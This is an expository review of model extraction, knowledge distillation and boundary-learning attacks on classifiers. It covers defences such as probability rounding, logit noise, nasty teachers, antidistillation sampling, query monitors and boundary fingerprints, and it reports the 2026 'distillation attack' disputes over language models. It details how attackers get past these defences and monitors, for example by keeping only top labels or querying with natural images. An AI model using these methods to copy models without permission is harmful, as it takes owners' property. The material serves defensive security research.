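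The counterfactuals may have helped more because they were realistic than because they lay close to the boundary. The service produced them with a generator trained on the private records, so they resembled real data much more than the attacker's random inputs did. When Ezzeddine and colleagues added noise to the generator's training to protect those records, fidelity on the credit data with 50 to 200 queries fell from 83–87% to 60–75%. This fits the idea that realistic inputs had helped the attacker, but the noise may also have moved the counterfactuals away from the boundary.

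## What defences show about how the routes differ

Ezzeddine and colleagues added noise to their generator to protect private records, but the noise also made the classifier harder to copy. Other defences are designed to prevent copying. If a defence blocks one route but not another, we can infer from the difference what the blocked route depends on. None of these defences hinders developers who distil their own model, because they still have the unprotected version.

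### Withholding or rounding probabilities

Returning only hard labels prevents equation-solving, because the attacker has no probabilities to turn into equations. The attacker has to find the boundary instead, which takes many more queries. Rounding the probabilities is a milder defence. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on their equation-solving attack, while rounding to two or three weakened it.

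Copying by training depends much less on precise answers. *ES Attack* (2020) describes an attack that trains a copy on synthetic images, and compares the copy's accuracy under two restrictions.

| Target model's task | All probabilities | Rounded probabilities | Only the highest few |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 93.19% | 92.58% | 88.76% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 80.79% | 80.31% | 69.64% |
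| MNIST digits | 92.03% | 96.69% | 95.43% |
| Japanese characters | 90.37% | 90.03% | 91.11% |

Rounding never lowered the copy's score by more than about 0.6 percentage points. On MNIST the score rose, probably by chance, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. Hiding all but the highest probabilities lowered the score by 11 points on CIFAR-10 but not at all on the two sets of handwritten characters.

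Withholding probabilities also hinders someone stealing a model less than someone building a substitute to craft adversarial examples. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) extracted classifiers of digits and traffic signs. Having probabilities instead of labels improved the transfer of adversarial examples in every setup but had almost no effect on fidelity.

Honest users keep the same accuracy under these restrictions but lose the confidence values. Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues point out in *Distilling the Undistillable* (2022) that many applications need the full set of scores.

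Defences that act only on the probabilities do not affect an attacker who uses only the labels. In an experiment in *QUEEN* (2024), a copy trained on hard labels was 83.78% accurate with no defence, and exactly as accurate under six defences that rounded, altered or withheld the probabilities. Two defences that changed some of the labels reduced this to 82.11% and 81.17%. They also reduced the protected model's own accuracy from 92.74% to about 90%, so honest users lost slightly more accuracy than the attacker did. When the attacker chose queries differently, one of these two defences lowered the copy's accuracy by 7.7 points.

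When a service returns only labels, the owner can change little in the output except the labels. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tested a defence that changes each label with a probability of 10%. Extraction still worked, even though the defence gave honest users a false answer to about one query in ten.

### Adding noise to the logits

*Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to the logits before the model computes its answer. It proves that more noise always means less agreement with the noise-free decisions, so an owner can choose how much agreement to give up and set the noise to match.

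The same noise has very different effects on the three routes. Suppose the owner of the two-input classifier adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its score. At (2, 1) the score is 2, and the noise will practically never change the label. At (0.501, 0), the last point in the bisection example, the score is 0.002, and the label is "positive" only 50.8% of the time. Bisection ends among points like this one, and it can't recover from a wrong label.

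Measuring a kink is even harder. With a step of 0.0001, noise of 0.1 in each output causes an error of about 2,400 in quantities that should be 6 and 3. If the noise changes with each query, the attacker can repeat queries and average the answers, but reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 600 million repetitions of each query. Training a student on many different inputs does some of this averaging automatically, because errors on similar inputs tend to cancel out. Noise therefore slows all three routes, but it slows direct recovery the most.

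### Teachers designed to mislead

Some defences keep the top class and corrupt the other probabilities. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, trained what they call a *nasty teacher*. They start with an ordinary model, whose probabilities are $p$, and train a second model of the same architecture, with probabilities $n$, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log n_y^{(1)} - \omega\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(n^{(T)}\,\|\,p^{(T)}\bigr).$$

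The first term rewards a high probability for the correct class $y$. Subtracting the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) rewards the new model for giving probabilities unlike the ordinary model's. The weight $\omega$ balances the two aims. The resulting model might correctly classify a photograph as a bird but also give "dog" a high probability for no good reason.

On CIFAR-100, the nasty teacher was 77.42% accurate and the ordinary one 77.44%, so honest users lost almost no accuracy. The nasty teacher's students did badly. Jandial and colleagues repeated the experiment and then found two ways to learn from the nasty teacher. The table gives the accuracy of two small networks in their tests.

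| How the student learned | MobileNetV2 | ShuffleNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, no teacher | 68.90% | 71.43% |
| Ordinary teacher | 72.75% | 74.43% |
| Nasty teacher | 3.15% | 63.67% |
| Nasty teacher, very high temperature | 71.01% | 74.04% |
| Nasty teacher, averaged with further models | 71.06% | 75.23% |

One method raises the temperature until the false peaks are no longer much larger than the other classes' probabilities, then mixes in the correct label to restore the right peak. The other trains further models, each to differ from the one before, and averages their outputs with the nasty teacher's. Averaging weakens the false peaks, which differ from model to model, and keeps the genuine similarities between classes, which recur. When Jandial and colleagues used the temperature method without any correct labels, a ShuffleNetV2 student's accuracy rose from 64.41% to 74.17%.

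The student that collapsed to 3.15% had the correct labels for all its training images and would have reached 68.90% by training without the teacher, so the collapse did not come from a limit on what could be learned from the teacher's outputs. A nasty teacher harms someone who applies the standard distillation loss without checking the result.

The nasty teacher defence should not work against the other routes. The nasty teacher is a network with ordinary weights, so direct recovery would produce a network with the same decisions and 77.42% accuracy. Boundary-learning uses only the top class, not the misleading probabilities.

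### Antidistillation and overconfident classifiers

Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, alter the answers instead of retraining the model. They adapted antidistillation sampling, a method developed for language models. The owner trains a small network as a stand-in for the attacker's student. For each input, the owner estimates how much it would set the stand-in back to learn a higher probability for class $i$. Call this harm $\Delta_i$. The service then returns

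$$\tilde p_i = \frac{p_i\,e^{\lambda\Delta_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{\lambda\Delta_j}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence.

This defence worked poorly at first because accurate classifiers are usually overconfident. For the median CIFAR-10 image, the target model gave its top class a probability above 0.99999 and the other nine classes together less than one in a million. Multiplying these tiny probabilities by a moderate factor has no noticeable effect on the student. But the target model is much less certain about a minority of images, and for those a moderate factor is enough to change the predicted class. On CIFAR-100, weak settings had no measurable effect on either model, while at $\lambda = 0.5$ the target model lost 12.2 points of accuracy and the student only 5.9.

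Ullah and Khojasteh therefore cap the strength separately for each input. If $t$ is the top class and $z$ are the logits, the cap is

$$\lambda(x) = \min_{j:\,\Delta_j > \Delta_t} \frac{z_t - z_j - m}{\Delta_j - \Delta_t},$$

where $m = 0.05$ is a small safety margin. The service uses the cap or the chosen $\lambda$, whichever is smaller, and leaves the answer alone if the cap is negative.

In the car example, the logits are 5 for "car", 2 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot". Suppose the harms are 0, 2 and 9. Truck would overtake car at a strength of 1.5, and carrot would overtake car at 0.56, so the strength is capped at 0.55. The service then reports 0.48 for car, 0.07 for truck and 0.45 for carrot, instead of the original probabilities of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. The label is still right, but a student would learn that this car is very similar to a carrot.

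To test the method, Ullah and Khojasteh gave an attacker all of the target model's training images, without their labels. The table shows the accuracy of the target model and the copies.

| Dataset | Target model | Copy, no defence | Copy, altered probabilities | Copy, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.70% | 81.44% | 51.80% | 81.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.23% | 47.34% | 29.95% | 47.01% |

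Fidelity fell from 83% to 52% on CIFAR-10 and from 49% to 31% on CIFAR-100. The target model's accuracy didn't change, because the cap keeps every label the same. Ullah and Khojasteh say the defence does no harm to users, which is true for users who read only the label. It would mislead anyone who relied on the probabilities, because it can give an unrelated class a probability of 45%.

The last column shows that the defence is weaker than the result suggests. An attacker can discard the altered probabilities, keep only the top class and get almost the same copy as before. The soft labels of these overconfident models were hardly more useful than hard labels even before the defence altered them.

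Probabilities can help a student more at a higher temperature. When the undefended CIFAR-100 model returned its probabilities at temperature 4, the student gained 4.7 points, and an outsider could compute those values from precise ordinary probabilities. On CIFAR-10, raising the temperature didn't help. In these tests, the defence therefore denies a sensible attacker at most about five points of accuracy. It doesn't affect boundary-learning, because it doesn't move the decision boundary.

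### Watching the queries

An owner can also look for signs of copying in the queries. Juuti and colleagues built a monitor, PRADA, on the idea that an attacker's queries are unnaturally spaced. It measures how far each new query is from the same customer's nearest earlier query that got the same class. For ordinary customers, these distances should roughly follow a bell curve. An attacker who shifts every image by a fixed step, or who keeps halving an interval, produces distances that cluster around particular values. PRADA raises an alarm when the distances fit a bell curve too poorly.

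On a digit classifier, PRADA detected Papernot and colleagues' boundary-learning attack after 120 queries, only 20 of which were synthetic. It detected a line search for the boundary after 5,560 queries, the first 5,000 of which were random. It raised no false alarms on the simulated honest customers. Monitoring does not change the classifier's answers, so honest users lose no accuracy unless they trigger a false alarm. With traffic signs, the setting strict enough to catch one of the attacks produced many false alarms on the runs of nearly identical photographs that a car sends as it approaches a sign.

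PRADA detects the regular spacing that a search for the boundary tends to leave between queries, rather than measuring how close each query is to the boundary. Not all synthetic queries have that spacing, and PRADA flagged none of the 300,000 images that *ES Attack* generated for a digit classifier.

Extraction with natural images undermines the assumption further. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, simulated Knockoff Nets, an attack that queries with unrelated photographs, by sending CIFAR-100 images to a CIFAR-10 classifier. With its threshold set to accept 95% of honest queries, PRADA accepted 95.5% of the attacker's, so it failed to distinguish the two.

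Natural images can still lie near the boundary even when nobody has searched for it. Mei and colleagues also tried rejecting queries that the target model answered with low confidence. At the same threshold, this check let through only 34% of the CIFAR-100 photographs. The rest got less confident answers than nearly all honest queries did, as one would expect of images between classes. But the same check let through 91% of handwritten digits sent to a clothing classifier, so closeness to the boundary is at best an unreliable sign of extraction.

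Mei and colleagues assumed instead that honest queries resemble the training data more than an attacker's do. Their monitor compares the last 16 or 32 queries from an account with the training images, using features from the target model's hidden layers. If the difference is too large, the service returns random answers. On CIFAR-10, the target model kept its accuracy of 94.27%, while the accuracy of a Knockoff Nets copy fell from 87.11% to 12.42%, close to guessing. A copy trained on hard labels for synthetic images fell from 89.01% to 10.24%. Across five datasets, honest users lost at most 0.37 points of accuracy.

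This monitor can't recognise an attacker whose images are of the same kind as the customers'. Mei and colleagues argue that someone with enough such images could train a model directly instead of extracting one, but this is true only if the images are labelled. Jagielski and colleagues' attacker had suitable unlabelled photographs and needed only 250 queries to make a good copy. The content of those queries would not distinguish them from a customer's.

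Neither team tested monitoring against direct recovery, but it should work well because searching for kinks takes millions or billions of queries, many of them almost identical and most of them meaningless as images. Changing the network itself has been less successful. TraintoDefend alters a network's training to make its weights harder to recover. It was the only defence researchers believed effective against direct recovery until *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* described an attack that overcomes it.

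### Recognising a copy by its boundary

If prevention fails, the owner may want to prove that a suspicious model is a copy. Watermarking does this by training the target model to give odd answers to a few secret inputs, but a copy may not reproduce those answers if the copier never sent those inputs. *CITED* (Shen, Seraj and colleagues, 2026) instead uses inputs near the decision boundary to identify copies of graph classifiers, such as a model that assigns each paper in a citation network to a subject.

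The owner scores each item by the gap between the model's two highest logits, minus a multiple of the entropy of the model's output probabilities (a measure of how evenly they are spread). The items with the lowest scores are those the model classifies with the least certainty, and the owner picks a secret *signature* from among them. Later, the owner sends the signature to the suspect model and counts how often its answers match the original model's. A match rate above a set threshold counts as evidence of copying.

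This doesn't make the copy any worse, and it doesn't affect honest users because the target model is unchanged. Shen and colleagues report that the signature identified copies more reliably than existing watermarks and fingerprints (tests based on a model's existing characteristics). Their setting probably helped, because the attacker's queries came from the same graph as the owner's signature and may have included some signature items.

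Shen and colleagues assume that extractors tend to query near the boundary and so reproduce the signature in the copy. An attacker who uses natural data may reproduce less of it. In Jagielski and colleagues' clothing experiment, copies of the same target model often disagreed with each other on adversarial examples, so even a genuine copy may fall well short of matching the target near the boundary. Direct recovery should reproduce the signature almost perfectly. The test is therefore most sensitive to the closest copies and could miss a rough one that is still accurate enough to sell.

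The test also works only if independently trained models have different boundaries. Beetham and colleagues' results partly support this. Adversarial examples transferred much better from their extracted copy than from a separately trained network, so the copy's boundary was evidently closer to the target's. But more than half of the separate network's examples also transferred, so its boundary had much in common with the target's. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that when a teacher had nearly memorised its training images, its student agreed with it hardly more often than an independently trained network did. They measured agreement on ordinary images, but if the models are as hard to tell apart near the boundary, no threshold will separate a copy from an independently trained model.

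The assumption can fail completely for simple models. The training loss of a logistic regression has a single lowest point, so two companies that train one on the same public data with the same settings will get the same boundary. A perfect match would then show only that they had used the same data.

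## Why the three are studied as separate problems

Knowledge distillation, model extraction and boundary-learning all involve sending inputs to a target model and learning from its outputs. They might therefore be the same problem, even though a defence against one often does not stop another.

### The argument for a single problem

The argument has four premises:

1. Each route chooses inputs.
2. Each route obtains the target model's answers to them.
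3. Each route fits a model to those answers.
4. Procedures that share these steps, and differ only in how they carry them out, are solutions to the same problem.

One formula covers the first three premises. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the chosen inputs, $a_i$ is the target model's answer to $x_i$, and $H$ is the set of models the copier is willing to consider, the copy is

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{h\in H}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\bigl(h(x_i),\,a_i\bigr),$$

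where $\ell$ is a penalty for each mismatch. The methods differ in what they put into the formula.

| Method | Inputs | Answers | Models considered | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | a transfer set | probabilities | usually smaller networks | cross-entropy |
| Learning-based extraction | whatever the attacker has or can generate | probabilities or hard labels | any network | cross-entropy |
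| Direct recovery | points around kinks | logits or probabilities | networks with the target's structure | any mismatch rules a model out |
| Boundary-learning | points found by bisection | hard labels | for instance, all linear classifiers | number of wrong labels |

The two-input classifier is consistent with this account. A student trained on three exact probabilities reaches the same weights that an attacker gets by solving equations from them, and 25 labels from bisection give nearly the same boundary.

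The fourth premise is the weakest. Ordinary training also fits the formula, with people supplying the answers, so shared steps alone would make training any classifier the same problem as copying one. But the three routes all get their answers from a classifier, which ordinary training does not. Unlike a person, a classifier normally gives a repeatable answer to any input, and at least one model, the target itself, fits all of its answers perfectly. Bisection, the search for kinks and queries with unrelated photographs all depend on this.

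### Where the argument fails

Direct recovery fits a model to answers by solving equations. It seems to contradict the third premise because it trains nothing, and Jagielski and Papernot (2020), in *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'*, call it a "completely different approach" from training a copy. In practice, though, the two overlap. Tramèr and colleagues solved their equations by minimising a training loss. The attack that Jagielski and Papernot describe sometimes measures a weight wrongly, and it corrects these errors with a technique inspired by learning. Similarly, an engineer can solve linear equations exactly by elimination or approximately by repeated correction, and both methods solve the same problem. Direct recovery and training differ in the resources they need and the guarantees they provide, but they can still be methods for the same task.

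Feature-based distillation is an exception to the second premise, because the student also learns from the teacher's hidden layers, which ordinary queries don't return. It's simpler to treat it as a different problem than to count hidden values as "answers", because then the weights could count as answers too, and copying a file would be a form of model extraction. Online distillation is also a different problem, because the teacher is still changing and there is no finished model to copy.

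Some boundary searches don't satisfy the third premise. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that only some of the attacks that make adversarial examples from a model's answers train a substitute model first. Others, such as HopSkipJump, find boundary points but never fit a model to them.

The objection about goals is harder to answer. The formula rewards agreement with the target model. That suits someone who wants fidelity, but not a developer who wants accuracy and would prefer better answers than the teacher's. The formula also doesn't directly reward transfer.

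However, the three routes don't each have a distinct goal. Someone who steals a model by extraction wants an accurate model, as does a developer distilling in-house, while someone who extracts a model to prepare a further attack has a different goal. Defining the problems by goal would therefore split model extraction in two.

The three names also describe different kinds of thing, so a single attack can be all three. "Distillation" is a way of training, "extraction" is a situation in which the copier lacks the owner's help, and "boundary-learning" is a way of choosing inputs. Ezzeddine and colleagues, for example, distilled networks without the owner's help, using counterfactual explanations that lay at or near the decision boundary.

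### Published views of the relation

*Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (Zhang, Fang and Shi, 2021) argues that distillation is a special case of extraction in which the copier can also use the teacher's internal values, structure and training data. This is reasonable if "extraction" means any transfer of a model's behaviour to another model. It fits less well with the paper's own definition, which is obtaining non-public information from a model whose internals are hidden, because developers who distil their own model already have that information.

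The experiments by Zhang and colleagues are better evidence for a close relation. They copied a classifier of clothing pictures without sending it any images from one of its ten classes, and the copy still recognised 92.9% of the test images in that class. Hinton and colleagues had found the same effect when distilling a digit classifier without any 3s. Zhang and colleagues then also removed every image that the target model gave more than a 10% probability of belonging to the missing class.

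| Classes left out | Recognised, other images kept | Recognised, images above 10% also removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 90.6% | 75.5% |
| 8 | 68.7% | 16.9% |

Even small probabilities were enough for the copy to learn about one missing class, but when eight were missing, it depended heavily on images that the target model rated as possible members of those classes.

Other researchers reverse the relation and treat distillation as a tool for extraction. *CREDIT* (2026) calls it the most common approach to extraction, and *Robust Privacy* (2026) describes it as a compression method that attackers adapted. Ullah and Khojasteh explain that an attacker without correct labels drops the label term from the distillation loss and keeps the rest. Both views can be right, because the first treats extraction as an aim and the second treats distillation as a technique.

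*How to steal modern NLP systems with gibberish?* (Krishna and Papernot, 2020) describes the usual extraction attack as "a process resembling distillation" but lists three differences. Distillers usually have the original training data or something similar, while extractors often have none of it. Distillers can also see confidence scores and perhaps hidden layers, while extractors may see only labels. Finally, distillers want a smaller model, while extractors have no need to compress anything. In their own attack, Krishna and Papernot queried a film-review classifier with random strings of words and produced a copy that was 90.1% accurate, compared with 93.1% for the original.

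All three differences have exceptions. Data-free distillation uses no original data, while more than a dozen of the attacks that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed assume data from the original distribution. Mukherjee and colleagues distilled a teacher using only its outputs. In self-distillation, the student is as large as the teacher. Krishna and Papernot's list describes typical cases well, but it isn't enough to classify unusual ones.

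*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide by staff of Japan's AI Safety Institute, describes the fundamental difference between distillation and extraction as one of "intent and legitimacy". In its account, authorised developers distil a model to make it more efficient, whereas extraction reproduces someone else's property without permission. The guide adds that many AI services prohibit distillation in their terms of service. That makes sense only if distillation can also be done without permission, so the guide doesn't quite follow its own distinction.

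Oliynyk and colleagues require the student to learn only from a finished teacher's outputs, a technical test that does not depend on permission or motive.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a company's app team wants a smaller version of the company's own classifier. The team has the training data, but finds it easier to query the public service, which returns only labels, than to get the weights from another department.

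In another case, a former employee has kept the training data but not the model, and queries the public service to copy it.

Finally, an auditor wants to know whether a lender treats two districts differently, and queries the lender's classifier to find where its decision changes. The table shows how each published view applies to these cases.

| View | Company copying its own model | Thief with the training data | Auditor |
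|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | distillation, and therefore extraction | extraction | extraction |
| Kiribuchi and colleagues | distillation | extraction | depends on permission and motive |
| Oliynyk and colleagues | a technique common to both | a technique common to both | neither, unless the auditor trains a copy |
| Krishna and Papernot | mostly distillation | mostly extraction | extraction |

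The company and the thief could send identical queries and run identical training code, which supports Kiribuchi and colleagues' view that the difference is one of permission.

Someone who steals a model's training data may already have most of what is valuable. If the data has labels, they can train an accurate classifier without querying the model, though it wouldn't be an exact copy. Shafran and colleagues found that access to data like the target's influenced the success of extraction more than any other factor. The thief needs the target model's answers mainly if they want fidelity to its predictions.

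Suppose the lender being audited uses the two-input classifier, where $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is debt, both in suitable units, and a positive output means approval. Applicants with a debt of 1 then need an income above 1. The auditor can find this threshold to within 0.001 using 13 queries, then repeat the search for otherwise identical applicants from the other district. If the second threshold is 1.2, applicants from that district need 20% more income for the same loan.

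The auditor can answer the question with these 26 queries, without building a copy. A copy with 95% fidelity might give the wrong answer if its mistakes were concentrated on applicants with incomes between 1 and 1.2. Kiribuchi and colleagues include decision boundaries among the things that extraction can recover, so technically the auditor is extracting part of the model. Intent also doesn't always determine whether the queries are legitimate, since a regulator may have legal authority to make them while a journalist with the same purpose may be breaking the lender's terms of service.

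Oliynyk and colleagues' test is the most useful of the four for predicting whether a method from one field will work in another, because readers can apply it by looking at the method itself. Only Kiribuchi and colleagues' distinction addresses the separate question of whether anyone has done something wrong.

### How separate fields formed

The fields started with different practical problems, and their habits still reflect this.

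| | Knowledge distillation | Model extraction | Boundary-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | ensembles that were too slow to use | evasion of spam filters, later theft from paid services | learning from chosen queries, later adversarial examples |
| Typical venues | machine-learning conferences | security and cryptography conferences | learning-theory and security conferences |
| Assumed access | weights and training data | a limited number of answers | often only hard labels |
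| Common measure | the student's accuracy | accuracy or fidelity for a given number of queries | transfer, or how little an image has to change |

Where a paper is published affects who reads and reviews it. Tramèr and colleagues presented their attacks on prediction services at USENIX Security, a computer-security conference, in 2016. Stanton and colleagues presented their study of students that fail to match their teachers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2021. This split has always had exceptions, such as Lowd and Meek's work on spam filters, published at a data-mining conference in 2005, and Knockoff Nets, which appeared at a computer-vision conference.

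The fields also tend to use different benchmarks. Of the 47 papers on copying image classifiers that Oliynyk et al. reviewed, 38 attacked classifiers for CIFAR-10, 21 for MNIST and only 8 for CIFAR-100. Stanton et al., Lanzillotta et al. and Morad et al. all ran major distillation experiments on CIFAR-100. A method's results on CIFAR-10's ten classes may be a poor guide to its results on CIFAR-100's hundred. The attack by Beetham et al., for example, worked far better on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100.

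Even within extraction, *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy et al., 2019) separates three goals: stealing a model's functionality, reproducing the model precisely, and building a substitute model for crafting adversarial examples. Orekondy and colleagues also tried an earlier extraction method on their more complex targets, and it did no better than chance.

### What separation gains and loses

Separate measures are useful because copiers have different costs. Beyer and colleagues' best ImageNet student needed a new answer from the teacher for every altered image, or roughly 12.5 billion answers over 9,600 passes through about 1.3 million photographs. Developers who have the teacher pay only for computation, but an outsider would pay about $1.25 million at Amazon's 2016 price.

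Querying each photograph only once would cost an attacker $130, but student models trained that way did no better than those trained on the correct labels. The best distillation method for a developer can therefore be a poor choice for an attacker, and researchers who ignored the number of queries would not notice the difference.

The main drawback of studying the three separately is that some comparisons between them have never been made. Oliynyk and colleagues leave open which distillation methods would work as attacks, and cite only two papers that have used the similarity between distillation and extraction to steal models. They also exclude attacks whose papers report only transfer, because those papers don't show how well the copy performs the target's task. Even transfer rates are hard to compare across papers. In 12 that report them, the largest permitted change to a pixel ranges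 from 0.01 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The fields have also reached seemingly conflicting conclusions about which inputs are most useful. Heo and colleagues improved their students by adding images from just beyond the teacher's boundary. Krishna and Papernot got better copies by training several versions of a target model and keeping only the queries on which all the versions agreed, which presumably lay far from the boundary. They suggest that these queries were closer to real text. The findings may be compatible, because Heo and colleagues already had real photographs. A copier without realistic data might need that first and benefit from boundary points only later. An experiment that varied both the realism of the inputs and their distance from the boundary could test this.

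Extraction researchers could also adopt more of the controls that distillation researchers use. Zhang and colleagues copied an everyday-object classifier that was 78.4% accurate. With 10,000 queries, a copy that started from weights trained on ImageNet reached 78.1%, while one that started from random weights reached 20.1%. Krishna and Papernot found a similar effect with a question-answering model. A copy that started from a pre-trained language model and was trained only on random words scored 79.1 out of 100, while one trained from scratch on the target's answers to the original training questions scored 70.3.

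Much of an attack's apparent success may therefore come from the copy's starting weights. Yet 29 of the 47 papers in Oliynyk and colleagues' review don't report whether the copy was pre-trained. Attack researchers could measure how much the target model's outputs contributed by training the same starting network without them, as distillation researchers often do.

Researchers in separate fields have also made the same discovery twice, for example that there are limits on how closely a trained copy matches its target. Their different measures are worth keeping, but they have little reason to develop and test their training methods separately.

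### "Distillation" as the name of an attack

In 2026, "distillation" became a common name for copying language models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to improve their models. Anthropic also called distillation a widely used and legitimate training method.

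*Issue Brief* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes "authorized" from "adversarial" distillation. The distinction involves access as well as permission, since authorized developers may train on a teacher's internal values, while adversaries often have only its outputs.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI adopted similar language in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique, but accused six Chinese companies of using it to maliciously extract "proprietary functionalities and capabilities".

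The researcher Nathan Lambert had already objected to the term "distillation attack" in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. He argued that some companies were abusing access to American models, but that the label would taint a standard technique and "jailbreaking" or "abuse" would be more accurate. There is plenty of evidence that the technique is standard. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* reports that developers of the year's leading models use it widely. The legal research group LawAI cites Elon Musk's court testimony that AI companies generally distil one another's models. Chinese officials made the same defence in talks with the US in July, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

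Lambert is right that the word "distillation" doesn't identify the misconduct, since the training method is the same with or without permission. His alternatives don't cover every case, because a company that trains a rival model on ordinary answers may break a service's terms without any jailbreaking. "Model extraction" already implied a lack of permission, but the term is now merging with "distillation". *RAPID* (2026), which defends image generators, says that model stealing is "also widely referred to as model distillation". *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes earlier attacks, most of them on classifiers, as the technical foundation of the new threat.

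The older results don't carry over directly, because copying a language model's capabilities is a different task from copying a classifier's decisions. Agreement between outputs shows whether two classifiers name the same class, but it is a poor measure of success for language models. Two of them can write different correct proofs of the same theorem, and one model can write a different proof each time. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) instead measures the student's accuracy on school mathematics problems.

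At each step, a language model acts as a classifier that chooses the next token. But Ullah and Khojasteh point out that a classification service can return every probability at once, whereas a language model normally returns one sampled token. In the three-class example with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, a classification service could return all three numbers in a single answer. Someone who saw only sampled classes would need about 2,200 answers to estimate the first probability with a standard error of 0.01.

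The copier may not want the whole model. Anthropic says the campaigns focused on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. According to the Reuters report, distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities but can preserve selected skills in a smaller one. The copy may also have many teachers. The US agencies list 12 models from four American developers as sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Fidelity to any one of those 12 would be a poor measure of whether the training succeeded.

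Some lessons from classifiers still apply. Libon and colleagues complain that researchers test defences for language models without agreeing on what an attacker can do. Oliynyk and colleagues had made a similar complaint about research on attacks on image classifiers. Most tests assume an attacker who sends each prompt once and trains on the unedited answers. When Libon and colleagues deleted repetitive passages from a defended model's answers, the student trained on them became significantly more accurate. Their co-author Florian Tramèr had also worked on the 2016 attacks on prediction services.

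Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, test whether a suspect language model behaves more like one distilled from a particular teacher or one trained independently. Individual answers provided too little evidence, so they had to combine the results from a whole set of test questions. Anyone trying to identify a copied classifier faces the same difficulty.
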